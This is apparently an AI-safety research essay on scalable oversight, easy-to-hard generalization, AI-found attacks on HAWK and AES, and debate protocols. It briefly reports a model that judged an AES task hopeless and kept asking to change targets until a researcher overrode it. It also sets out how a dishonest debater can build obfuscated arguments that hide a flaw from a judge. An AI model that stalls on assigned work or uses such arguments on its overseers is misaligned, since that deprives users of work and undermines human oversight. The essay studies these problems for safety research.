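In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argues that most real-world problems lie outside NP. He imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers who build it do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker may still be unable to tell whether his own part was sound. Wentworth also doubts that he could verify which refrigerator best serves his long-term values. A commenter replied that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the mathematical sense, because nobody can describe a procedure that would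 solve it, however slowly. If so, it is even less like finding a cipher key, which can be done slowly by trying every key.

Cryptography does include questions whose answers are hard to check. Another commenter pointed out that making a semiprime is easy, but verifying that a given number is one would require factoring it. An experimenter could make a number and ask a model whether it is a semiprime, and only she would know the answer. This would imitate a task that supervisors can't check. But a model that knew the factors could reveal them, which would make its answer easy to check. A chemist who knows from long experience that a reaction won't work can't give a layperson such short and convincing evidence.

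### Two ways of knowing an answer

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, suggests a hypothesis that helps explain the chemist's difficulty. There are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, and by learning from data and generalizing, as in recognizing a pattern. An expert can often be justified in being 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument whose every step a layperson could verify. Her concepts let her reason in a few steps, but she may trust them because of experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

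Finding a cipher key takes only step-by-step reasoning, but the GPQA questions seem to need both kinds of knowledge. *Theoria* (2026) tried to rewrite a model's answers to 65 of the Diamond questions as steps that a judge could check. The model had answered 59 correctly, but the method certified only 33 of those, along with one wrong answer. It declined the other 26, or 44% of the correct answers, because it could not turn the reasoning into checkable steps. This shows that a model can be right far more often than it can currently prove, although a better method might have found the missing steps.

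Chess players also use both reasoning and experience. A strong player can prove a short checkmate by going through the replies, but she usually knows that a bishop is badly placed because she has seen many games in which a similar bishop was useless. In code review, a reviewer can find a loop that stops too early by reasoning through the code. She may know from experience that a project stores all times in UTC, and an outsider won't see a bug that breaks this convention until someone writes the rule down.

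If Barnes and Christiano are right, a cryptographic puzzle can represent tasks that need long chains of reasoning, but not tasks that depend on learned concepts, which training on easy examples might teach or draw out. However, they offer the distinction as a working hypothesis, and it isn't always sharp. AlphaZero trained its network to predict the results of its own searches, so some of what looks like intuition in its play began as step-by-step calculation.

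### Problems that may need plain search

Someone who wants to use cryptographic puzzles as stand-ins can reply that insight doesn't help with some real problems either. A chemist may have to test thousands of compounds because no theory predicts which one will work, and an engineer may have to search for a rare combination of conditions that makes a system fail.

Chemical screening resembles a key search in some ways, but a weak result can be informative, since molecules with similar structures often behave similarly. Researchers may also find a clue outside the experiments. Around 1970, Tu Youyou's group in Beijing was testing herbal extracts against malaria, and sweet wormwood gave inconsistent results. Tu then read a fourth-century text that described soaking the plant in cold water, and suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient. Extraction at a lower temperature led to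 the drug artemisinin.

Rare interactions can also be easier to find than they seem. Suppose that a program has 100 on/off settings and crashes only when five of them have particular values. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five settings and 32 ways to set each group, which makes 2.4 billion possible causes. But the other 95 settings don't matter, so a tester who sets all 100 at random has a 1 in 32 chance of causing the crash. Once it happens, she can identify the five by changing one setting at a time, which takes 100 more tests. The search would be as hopeless as looking for a cipher key only if the crash depended on nearly all the settings. If it depended on all 100, the chance per test would be about 1 in $10^{30}$.

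Bugs that depend on timing are harder to provoke. A race condition, for example, appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. A developer quoted in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) called this kind of bug "borderline impossible to catch on the fly", but he was talking about a three-minute review and thought an AI system could probably find one.

Automated searches also depend on knowing where to look. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. *Following Dragons* (2026) used comments from code reviews to direct fuzzing towards suspicious code. The fuzzer found 31 bugs when people turned the comments into annotations for it and 47 when a language model did. The study attributes the improvement to the model's ability to locate the relevant code, which it did for 74.8% of the security-related comments, compared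 with 31.6% for people.

A program can contain a real cryptographic puzzle. For example, it might misbehave only when the hash of its input matches a stored value. A reviewer could not work out which input triggers the fault, but she could notice the odd comparison and reject the change, so she may not need to solve the puzzle.

The evidence that important scientific or engineering tasks require search, with no insight available to shorten it, is therefore weak. It consists mostly of plausible examples and opinions such as the developer's, and it doesn't show how common such tasks are. Such tasks are also hard to rule out, because a problem with no insight to find looks the same as one whose insight nobody has found yet. Before Tu read the old text, her group could not have known which kind of problem it faced.

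## How far training on easy problems carries over when there is something to learn

Models can get better at exam questions with training, and the questions come with answers, so researchers can use them to measure how much training on easy questions helps with hard ones. Hase and colleagues did this with four sets of questions: school science (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (part of a larger test called MMLU), trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8k). Their main model was Meta's Llama-2 70B, released in 2023. They repeated parts of the work on smaller Llama-2 models and on two other models of the period, Mixtral and Qwen.

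They counted in-context learning as "training", though it only shows the model solved examples in its prompt and doesn't change its weights. Most of their tests used this method, with eight or ten examples. They also trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the model's internal activations and fine-tuned a small set of added weights (QLoRA), each time with only 160 examples.

They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and how poorly smaller language models predicted the answer. These measures agreed only weakly, but under almost all of them the main model did worse on harder questions. The table shows the supervision gap recovered for in-context learning with Llama-2 70B, with 95% confidence intervals. This is the share of the gain from hard examples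 that easy examples also achieved.

| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Supervision gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1 or 2 reasoning steps | 4 or 5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Easy examples were therefore nearly as good as hard ones, but only the school science result is precise. The interval for the trivia questions runs from −21% to 165%. Hase and colleagues call their results statistically significant, although the MMLU and trivia results narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold by their own test.

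Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. On college questions, in-context examples from eighth-grade science gave 74% of the benefit of college examples. Ten examples from third-grade science still gave 57% of the benefit of ten college examples. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, training on easy questions often gave higher scores on hard questions than training on hard questions did. The same was true when hard labels were wrong twice as often, provided at least 10% of the easy labels were wrong.

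### Evaluators trained on easier mathematics

Sun and colleagues thought that the ability to judge solutions might carry over better than the ability to write them. They used the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematical language model from 2023. One copy generated solutions to competition problems. Another, the evaluator, learned from problems at levels 1 to 3 to predict whether each step of a solution was correct. It then scored attempts at problems of all five levels.

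They used the scores to weight a vote. Suppose seven attempts at a problem give the answer 12 and the evaluator scores each at 0.2, while four attempts give 15 and score 0.6 each. A plain majority vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15, by 2.4 to 1.4. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the larger model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test that covered all levels. Plain majority votes over 256 attempts, by generators trained on the same easy levels, reached at most 46.0%. Weighting helped more on the harder problems. An evaluator trained only on introductory problems also helped with programming. When it chose the best of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 6.0% to 10.7%.

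Reinforcement learning, in which the evaluator's scores reward the generator during training, improved the smaller model mostly on easy problems. Its overall accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous best result for a model trained on all five levels. On levels 1 to 3, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, or about 23 more problems solved. On levels 4 and 5, it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more.

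An evaluator can pick out the right answer only if it is among the attempts. Llemma's attempts at hard mathematics problems sometimes included the right answer, and the evaluator could then find it. Cipher keys of any length are easy to check, but an evaluator would not help with 1,024 guesses at a 128-bit key, because the right key is practically never among them.

### Hard for people or hard for models

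Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer, and they attribute the conflict mainly to how earlier researchers had measured difficulty. They ignored human opinions and collected the published results of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each of six sets of questions. They then applied item response theory, which examiners use to compare questions in school tests. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, chosen to fit the observed results as well as possible:

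$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a model whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

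Training on one group usually helped most with groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and when the gap was large, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest tenth improved on neighbouring groups but did poorly from the sixth group upwards. On GSM8k, transfer was moderate for the Qwen models and mostly absent for the Llama models.

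The model-based ranking often differs from human expectations. The hardest tenth includes a question for third-graders about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, while a question for eighth-graders about the harm a dam can do falls in the easiest tenth. The number of reasoning steps had a moderate correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8k, but only −0.08 on competition mathematics. A set of questions that people call hard may therefore include many that are easy for a language model, and good results on it would exaggerate the transfer from easy to hard problems.

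This explanation is good but probably incomplete. Hase and colleagues also found strong transfer with their one model-based measure of difficulty. But that measure used models of about 7 billion parameters to decide what was hard for a model of 70 billion, which might well have known the answers. Hase and colleagues also compared training on easy problems with training on hard ones, whereas Kordi and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues saw almost no gain from training at any difficulty, so there was little gain from hard training for easy training to match. The models Kordi and colleagues used had also already learned to follow instructions, while Llama-2 70B was a base model that had only learned to predict text, so a few examples could improve it more.

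Experiments with reinforcement learning mostly support the pessimists. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on one of five difficulty levels did best overall when that level was 4 or 5, and those trained on easier problems failed to improve on harder ones. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on 256 easy and 256 hard problems together, and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At first the model solved more of the hard problems than one trained on the hard problems alone, but it levelled off at a lower score.

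These two results are closer than any structureless puzzle to the failure that oversight researchers fear, because the models learned something from hard problems that they did not learn from easy ones.

### Drawing out old knowledge or learning a new method

Training on easy problems might draw out knowledge that a model already has, or it might teach a method that the model can apply to harder problems. Hase and colleagues favour the first explanation for their results and say they do not claim to have taught entirely new skills.

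Llama-2 70B solved 4.8% of the GSM8k problems with no examples and 56.2% with eight worked examples drawn from the full range of difficulty. Eight word problems are too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of it. It may partly have needed to see how to set out an answer. Hase and colleagues tested this idea on MMLU and StrategyQA, using trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy still depended on how hard the example questions were, so they concluded that format alone did not explain the transfer.

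More recent experiments have drawn out knowledge with training even less related to the task. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a linear probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the figure was only 67%. Comparing numbers teaches nothing about malicious commands, so the larger model must already have represented the difference in a form the probe could use.

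*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models only on labels that the models had generated themselves. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained this way scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

If training only draws out what a model already knows, easy and hard examples may work equally well because the model learns nothing new from either. Recovering nearly 100% of the supervision gap is then less encouraging than it looks. Sun and colleagues saw a hint of this when they trained generators directly. With lower-quality worked solutions, their larger model scored 24.8% after training on easy problems and 25.6% after training on all levels. With better solutions, the scores rose to 32.2% and 35.4%, and the difference grew. They suspect that a model learns the principles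 from good solutions but little beyond the format from poor ones.

Trying to draw out what a model knows can also draw out the wrong knowledge. When Canavan and colleagues added a note that some character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were true, the predictions of the probe trained on numbers followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on arithmetic. They warn that earlier tests of easy-to-hard training may have overstated how well it works because the test questions had none of these complications.

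Some of the apparent transfer may be memorized answers to hard questions, because Hase and colleagues could not check whether their test questions had appeared in the models' original training text. They noticed that Qwen's training data seemed to include StrategyQA. Using newly written problems avoids this difficulty, as does using models whose training data is fully known.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small language models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems in a chosen range of difficulty. Before reinforcement learning, the models could solve almost no problems with 15 to 20 operations, even in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could occasionally solve, made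 them better at those with 15 to 20 as well. Training on problems they could already solve reliably raised their chance of solving similar ones at the first attempt, but did not raise the share they could solve within 128 attempts.

This is probably the best evidence that models can learn something from easier problems that they could not do before. What they learned was to build longer chains from operations they already knew, and without some prior knowledge the training failed. In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved the same arithmetic to an unfamiliar setting, as one might replace the animals in a zoo with the teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning on the new setting failed if it had made up 0.1% or less of the original training data. At 1%, all of it two-operation problems, the models went on to solve problems with 20 operations. (The reinforcement learning included problems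 that long, so this result does not show that easy training alone would have been enough.)

Other experiments fit this pattern:

- *SkillFactory* (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training with three numbers, the best method solved 25.1% of puzzles with four to six, compared with about 16% for reinforcement learning alone.
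- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models trained on families of programming problems could handle harder variants and new combinations, with less success as complexity grew. They did worst on problems that called for an unconventional approach.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports little transfer from basic skills to harder tasks that also required skills absent from the training.

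The two explanations therefore apply to different situations. A few easy examples can draw out what a model already knows, however hard people find the question. Longer training can teach a model to combine familiar steps in longer chains, but there is little evidence that training on easy problems teaches concepts that only the harder ones need. Most models get the hardest questions in Kordi and colleagues' ranking wrong, so they may have little knowledge to draw out. This would explain much of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues, though neither team tested it.

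### What a structureless puzzle would have predicted

Someone who used a structureless puzzle to forecast these results in 2023 would have expected training on easy questions to leave scores on hard ones unchanged, recovering 0% of any gap. On ARC, it recovered 96%, give or take 10. They would also have expected hard examples to be useless, but eight of them in a prompt raised GSM8k scores by about 51 percentage points. Their forecasts for MMLU and StrategyQA would have been poor too, although those measurements are too imprecise to show how poor.

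Her forecast would have been more accurate for the widest gaps in difficulty that Kordi and colleagues tested, where training on easy problems often gave no benefit. But the puzzle would have given her no reason to expect transfer between neighbouring groups, or to expect that training could make a model worse. On the problems in *POPE*, she would have been right that practice on easy problems gives little lasting help, but wrong about practice on hard ones, which did help. Her errors vary too much between datasets for her to correct the forecast by a fixed amount.

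All of these tests used questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions, for which almost no amount of human effort can produce reliable labels. Most of the tests also don't involve what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, on which experts may disagree about what counts as success.

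## When a cipher thought to have no shortcut turned out to have one

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two results that make it harder to sort problems into those with something to learn and those without. Its language model Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the Mythos 5 in the codebreaking tests above, had found faster attacks on two cryptographic designs that experts had studied for years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks, one on HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents, and the other on AES with only seven of its ten rounds.

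### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to stay secure even against quantum computers. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency NIST admitted HAWK to the third round of a competition for such schemes, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine remaining candidates.

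A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK disguises the simplest lattice. In a two-dimensional example, the secret key might be the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1). You can reach every corner on the graph paper by adding and subtracting copies of these arrows. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3, which fixes the angle between them.

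An attacker looks for combinations of the arrows that have length 1 and meet at right angles. The first arrow minus the second has squared length 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1. Twice the second minus the first has squared length 4 × 2 − 4 × 3 + 5 = 1. These two combinations are perpendicular, and from them she can work out a key that works as well as the original for signing. This takes a minute with two arrows, but even HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers, has 512 dimensions.

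A symmetry of a lattice moves it onto itself, as a quarter turn does to the grid on graph paper. HAWK's lattice has a vast number of symmetries, but the disguise hides all but a few trivial ones. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew one of the hidden symmetries could reduce the problem to at most half as many dimensions, which would halve the scheme's security in bits. They knew of no way to find such a symmetry, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

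Mythos Preview found a way. The entries in a HAWK key are polynomials in a symbol ζ, and replacing ζ with −ζ reverses the sign of every odd power, so that 3 + 2ζ − ζ² becomes 3 − 2ζ − ζ². If $B$ is the secret key, a two-by-two table of such polynomials, and $\tau(B)$ is the same table after the replacement, the attacker wants to know

$$V = B^{-1}\,\tau(B)$$

She can't calculate $V$ directly without the secret key. But *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that $V$ satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions, and $V$ is one of its shortest arrows. An algorithm by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, can find all the shortest arrows by searching in only about half of those dimensions at a time. HAWK-256 has 258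 of these arrows, and checking which coefficients are odd singles out $V$ and its opposite. $V$ supplies the missing symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles turns that symmetry into a working key.

The work for one search in $d$ dimensions grows roughly as $2^{0.292d}$, so halving the dimension takes the square root of the cost.

| Version | Search dimension before | Search dimension after | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
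|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

The estimates for HAWK-256 come from Anthropic's post and use a different measure from the other two, so the rows are not comparable. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that the technical paper gives the earlier estimate as $2^{62}$, not $2^{64}$. The designers proposed the two larger versions of HAWK for actual use, and attacking either would still take far too much computation to be practical.

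The attack on HAWK-256 works from start to finish, and Straznickas and Weis used it to recover working keys for two public keys. The Hacker News (2026) gives its expected running time as about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of the model worked together, and one dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another got it to work. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

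Anthropic told the HAWK team about the attack in June. The team confirmed it and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, saying that straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. Another cryptographer, Daniel Apon, reported within hours of the announcement that he had also found the result correct.

Hengyi Luo posted a separate attack to NIST's public forum and attributed it to GPT-5.6 working with minimal human guidance. The preprint is dated 17 July, before Anthropic's announcement. Its method is different, and weaker because it would need a search in 193 dimensions for HAWK-256. The HAWK team was still verifying the attack at the end of July.

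### Seven rounds of AES

The previous best attack on seven-round AES dated from 2013. In that attack, the attacker chooses a huge number of messages, obtains their encrypted forms, guesses parts of the key, and works inwards from both ends of the cipher. For each guess, she calculates a fingerprint of the middle of the cipher and looks it up in an enormous table. One of the things she has to guess is a byte, which has 256 possible values.

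Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker can skip that guess. At first the new fingerprint took more computation than it saved. Further improvements cut the work for each table entry from about 500,000 lookups to about 400. The attack's running time fell from $2^{99}$ steps to between $2^{89.3}$ and $2^{91.4}$, a speedup of 200 to 800 times, depending on how one measures it.

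Nobody could carry out the attack, because it needs the encrypted forms of $2^{105}$ chosen messages. At a billion messages a second, collecting them would take more than a quadrillion years. Collecting the data was already harder than doing the calculation, so speeding up the calculation doesn't make the attack as a whole much more feasible. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* describes another variant that balances the amounts of data and calculation better and reduces the larger of the two from $2^{99}$ to $2^{96.3}$, a factor of about six.

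The model initially judged that no improvement was possible, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher, and suggested changing the target. The researcher replied that models tend not to try when they think a problem is impossible, and the model then rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more prompts, refusing in one of them another request to switch ciphers. Mythos Preview found the Möbius Bridge at the end of that period, after several hundred million tokens (units of text) of work.

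The model's first judgement was partly right, since there was nothing easy to find. But the researcher was right to ignore it. A model that has read the cryptographic literature has seen many statements that AES is secure, and it may treat them as a reason not to look for a shortcut.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, rates the HAWK attack as much more significant than the AES attack. He calls the HAWK attack very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard, though he notes that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. He describes the AES attack as "a small increment in our knowledge", interesting mainly for its technique. He adds that nobody can run it, so it is unclear how much of the calculated speedup would be achieved in practice.

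### How much "no known shortcut" is worth

The estimate of $2^{64}$ for HAWK-256 was based on the best attack published at the time, and a better attack has since made it out of date. If the new attack takes under four hours, an attack matching the old estimate would have taken very roughly 28,000 years on the same server. An experimenter who had used HAWK-256 keys as unsolvable puzzles in June would have found in July that each could be solved in hours.

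However, HAWK was a much weaker candidate for an unstructured puzzle than the headline suggests. It belongs at the structured end of the scale from hash functions to lattice problems. It was also new, dating from 2022. Its designers had deliberately pushed it towards maximum efficiency, and Ducas says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that they went "one step too far". He adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. NIST had asked for more analysis of the problem HAWK rests on, and Van Gent and Pulles had published a description of what an attacker would need to find.

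Green explains why public-key schemes are generally more exposed to new attacks than block ciphers such as AES. A public-key scheme needs a one-way function that the key's owner can still reverse. People have found only a handful of mathematical structures that allow this, and too few researchers have studied them to rule out better attacks. By contrast, the designer of a block cipher can make the scrambling as messy as she likes, and Green doubts that more hours of the same kind of intelligence will untangle it.

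The AES result supports him. Over 13 years, the best attack on seven rounds of AES-128 improved by a modest factor, and the full cipher has three more rounds. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, the best attack on the full cipher is only about four times faster than trying every key.

Less-studied ciphers have done worse. LEA is an international standard for low-power devices, with 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can now recover a 13-round key from fewer than $2^{30}$ messages in under an hour on a desktop computer. The company has yet to publish the details and says that some keys are harder to recover than others. Even so, someone who used weakened versions of LEA as puzzles of graded difficulty would have to change the rating of the 13-round version from impossible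 to easy, although the rating of the full cipher would stay the same. The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, but gained less than a factor of ten against the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

A full-strength symmetric design can fail too. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, draws attention to a previously unknown design flaw that models found in SpoC, an encryption scheme, and that lets an attacker recover its key. SpoC never became a deployed standard. So the designs that have kept their margins are mainly the ones that many people have attacked for a long time, which makes them the safest choice for a puzzle that is supposed to have no shortcut. (There is some selection in this evidence, because Anthropic lists the ciphers on which the model made progress and not any on which it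 made none.)

Reports of a shortcut can also be wrong. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) proposed an attack that would run in polynomial time if four plausible assumptions held. A working attack of this kind would have broken HAWK at every size. Saarinen tested it on tiny versions of the problem with the help of AI models and reported the results in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16, and he traced the failures to the fourth assumption.

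Anthropic's attack still takes exponential time, so HAWK still counts as hard by the cryptographers' definition, but a puzzle must now be roughly twice as large to be infeasible.

### Breaking a key and finding an attack

Breaking one HAWK-256 key with the released program takes a few hours of computing. Breaking a second takes about as long, and having the first key doesn't help, as one would expect of a puzzle with nothing to learn. Finding the attack was a different kind of task. It had to happen only once, and it made every later key much easier to break, as a learnable insight does.

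The research also had the other features that distinguish science from guessing keys. Partial progress was valuable, since van Gent and Pulles had solved half the problem, although they could not break anything. Van Gent now thinks only one modest step was missing. Expertise mattered, because the attack combines several published tools. The new idea also applies beyond HAWK's number system, and Straznickas and Weis could work out which other systems it threatens.

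Small cases also helped. On a single processor core, the released program solves a version one-sixteenth the size of HAWK-256 in 0.7 seconds, one-eighth in 1.4 seconds, one-quarter in 19 seconds and half in 8.6 minutes. A researcher can therefore test a new idea quickly before trying it at full size. Saarinen also used small cases to show that a method did not work. Easy instances can thus help someone find an attack, although they don't help her guess the next key.

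Saarinen draws a related distinction between two uses of AI. In one, a network trains on samples of messages, encrypted messages or keys, as Gohr's did with Speck and those in the *SALSA* series did with learning with errors. In the other, a language model analyses the algorithm itself. The proofs that nothing can be learned from pseudorandom labels cover both uses, but they assume that the function is pseudorandom. An efficient attack on a design shows that this assumption was false for that design, so it does not contradict the proofs.

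Confusing the two uses has already led to a bad forecast. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* revisits its author's 2025 argument that AI could not break modern encryption, largely because a network cannot learn a good cipher from its output. He still thinks that argument is right, and Anthropic's work did not test it. But he concedes that he was wrong to expect AI not to affect the mathematics of cryptography. He had given only a few sentences to the possibility of a model working as a researcher.

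The same thing could happen to an experimenter, because the kind of task a puzzle sets depends partly on the solver's time and tools. If she gives a small model a HAWK-256 public key and asks for an immediate answer, she is testing whether it can guess. But if she gives a frontier model the same key along with the published literature, a computer and a week, she has set it a research problem, even if she didn't mean to.

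Mythos Preview's work had something in common with a key search, given how many tokens it used to search through ideas. But a failed idea can contain something useful, as the one that the first copy of the model dismissed did, whereas a wrong key gives no information about the right one. Other people were also close behind. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted on 30 July, describes another attack that reaches the same 193 dimensions as the GPT-5.6 attack. If these groups had been guessing keys, it would have been an extraordinary coincidence for several of them to succeed within two weeks, but researchers often arrive at related ideas at about the same time once the groundwork is there.

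Ducas thinks the groundwork was the harder part. He told Leiden University that the last step tends to be easier once researchers know what they are aiming for, and in this case people had already chosen the direction. The HAWK result is therefore good evidence that a model can complete a line of research, but weaker evidence that it can start one. It provides no evidence about easy-to-hard training, because nobody trained the model on easy schemes and compared the outcome.

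The two attacks also differ in how hard they are to check. Anyone can run the HAWK program and see whether the key it produces signs a message correctly. The released AES code recovers a full key only from a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. For the real cipher, it measures parts of the attack and projects the total. The model took about a week to devise the attack, and two researchers who were not experts in cryptography then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green finds that models are much better at producing results that look real but are misleading than at producing real ones. A supervisor who receives a claim like the AES one can't check it by testing a key and must instead check a long argument in which any step might be wrong.

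## Arguments whose flaws are as hard to find as prime factors

A second AI system could help a supervisor check a long argument by looking for a wrong step. This is the idea behind AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue opposite sides of a question. One supports its answer with several smaller claims, the other disputes one of those, and they repeat this until they disagree about something simple enough for a human judge to settle. Training rewards whichever system wins.

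*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program. The reviewing system claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system traces the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, where the function calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

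The reviewer could win that debate because it knew where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often avoid such a loss by making an argument with a mistake that neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it is the strongest reason to think that some oversight tasks resemble cryptographic puzzles.

### No factor below X and none above it

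Their simplest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit semiprime from the RSA challenge, has any prime factors. The honest debater says it does. She runs a primality test, which can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if she could always say which, she could factor the number.

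The example needs a small correction. A semiprime with two different prime factors has one below its square root and one above, so the honest debater can identify a false claim for any X. For example, the square root of 568,567 is just over 754, so if X is 600, she knows there is a factor above 600 without knowing that it is 887. Limiting both claims to numbers up to the square root restores the difficulty, because exactly one claim is then false and she can't tell which. If she could, she would halve the range with each correct objection and find the factor 641 after at most ten objections, or a factor of RSA-2048 after about a thousand.

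The dishonest debater can also complain that one of the steps in her proof must be wrong, though he doesn't know which. The judge therefore sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it has a flaw but can't point to it. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If the dishonest debater has divided the numbers into a million ranges and claimed that each contains no factors, 999,999 of his claims are true.

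Barnes and Christiano don't believe this particular example would cause trouble for debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Failing to find a flaw would then be evidence for the proof but not for the argument about the million ranges. A judge could also learn to reject any argument that amounts to a list of places where nobody has found a factor.

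### The same difficulty in physics

Barnes and Christiano's real concern came from debates between people about physics puzzles, such as ones involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, for every physics question they studied, a debater could construct a false argument that hid its mistake and looked like an honest one.

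The honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two of them contained around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was whether it was practically certain or 96% likely. To favour the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

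A debater can build such an argument without cryptography. Suppose he has to defend a false statement F. He picks another statement, A, that both sides consider as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is wrong. Only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. He can then split each claim in the same way, using new statements, and after ten rounds he has 1,024 claims, of which one is false. In a real debate, A also has to sound like something an honest debater would bring up.

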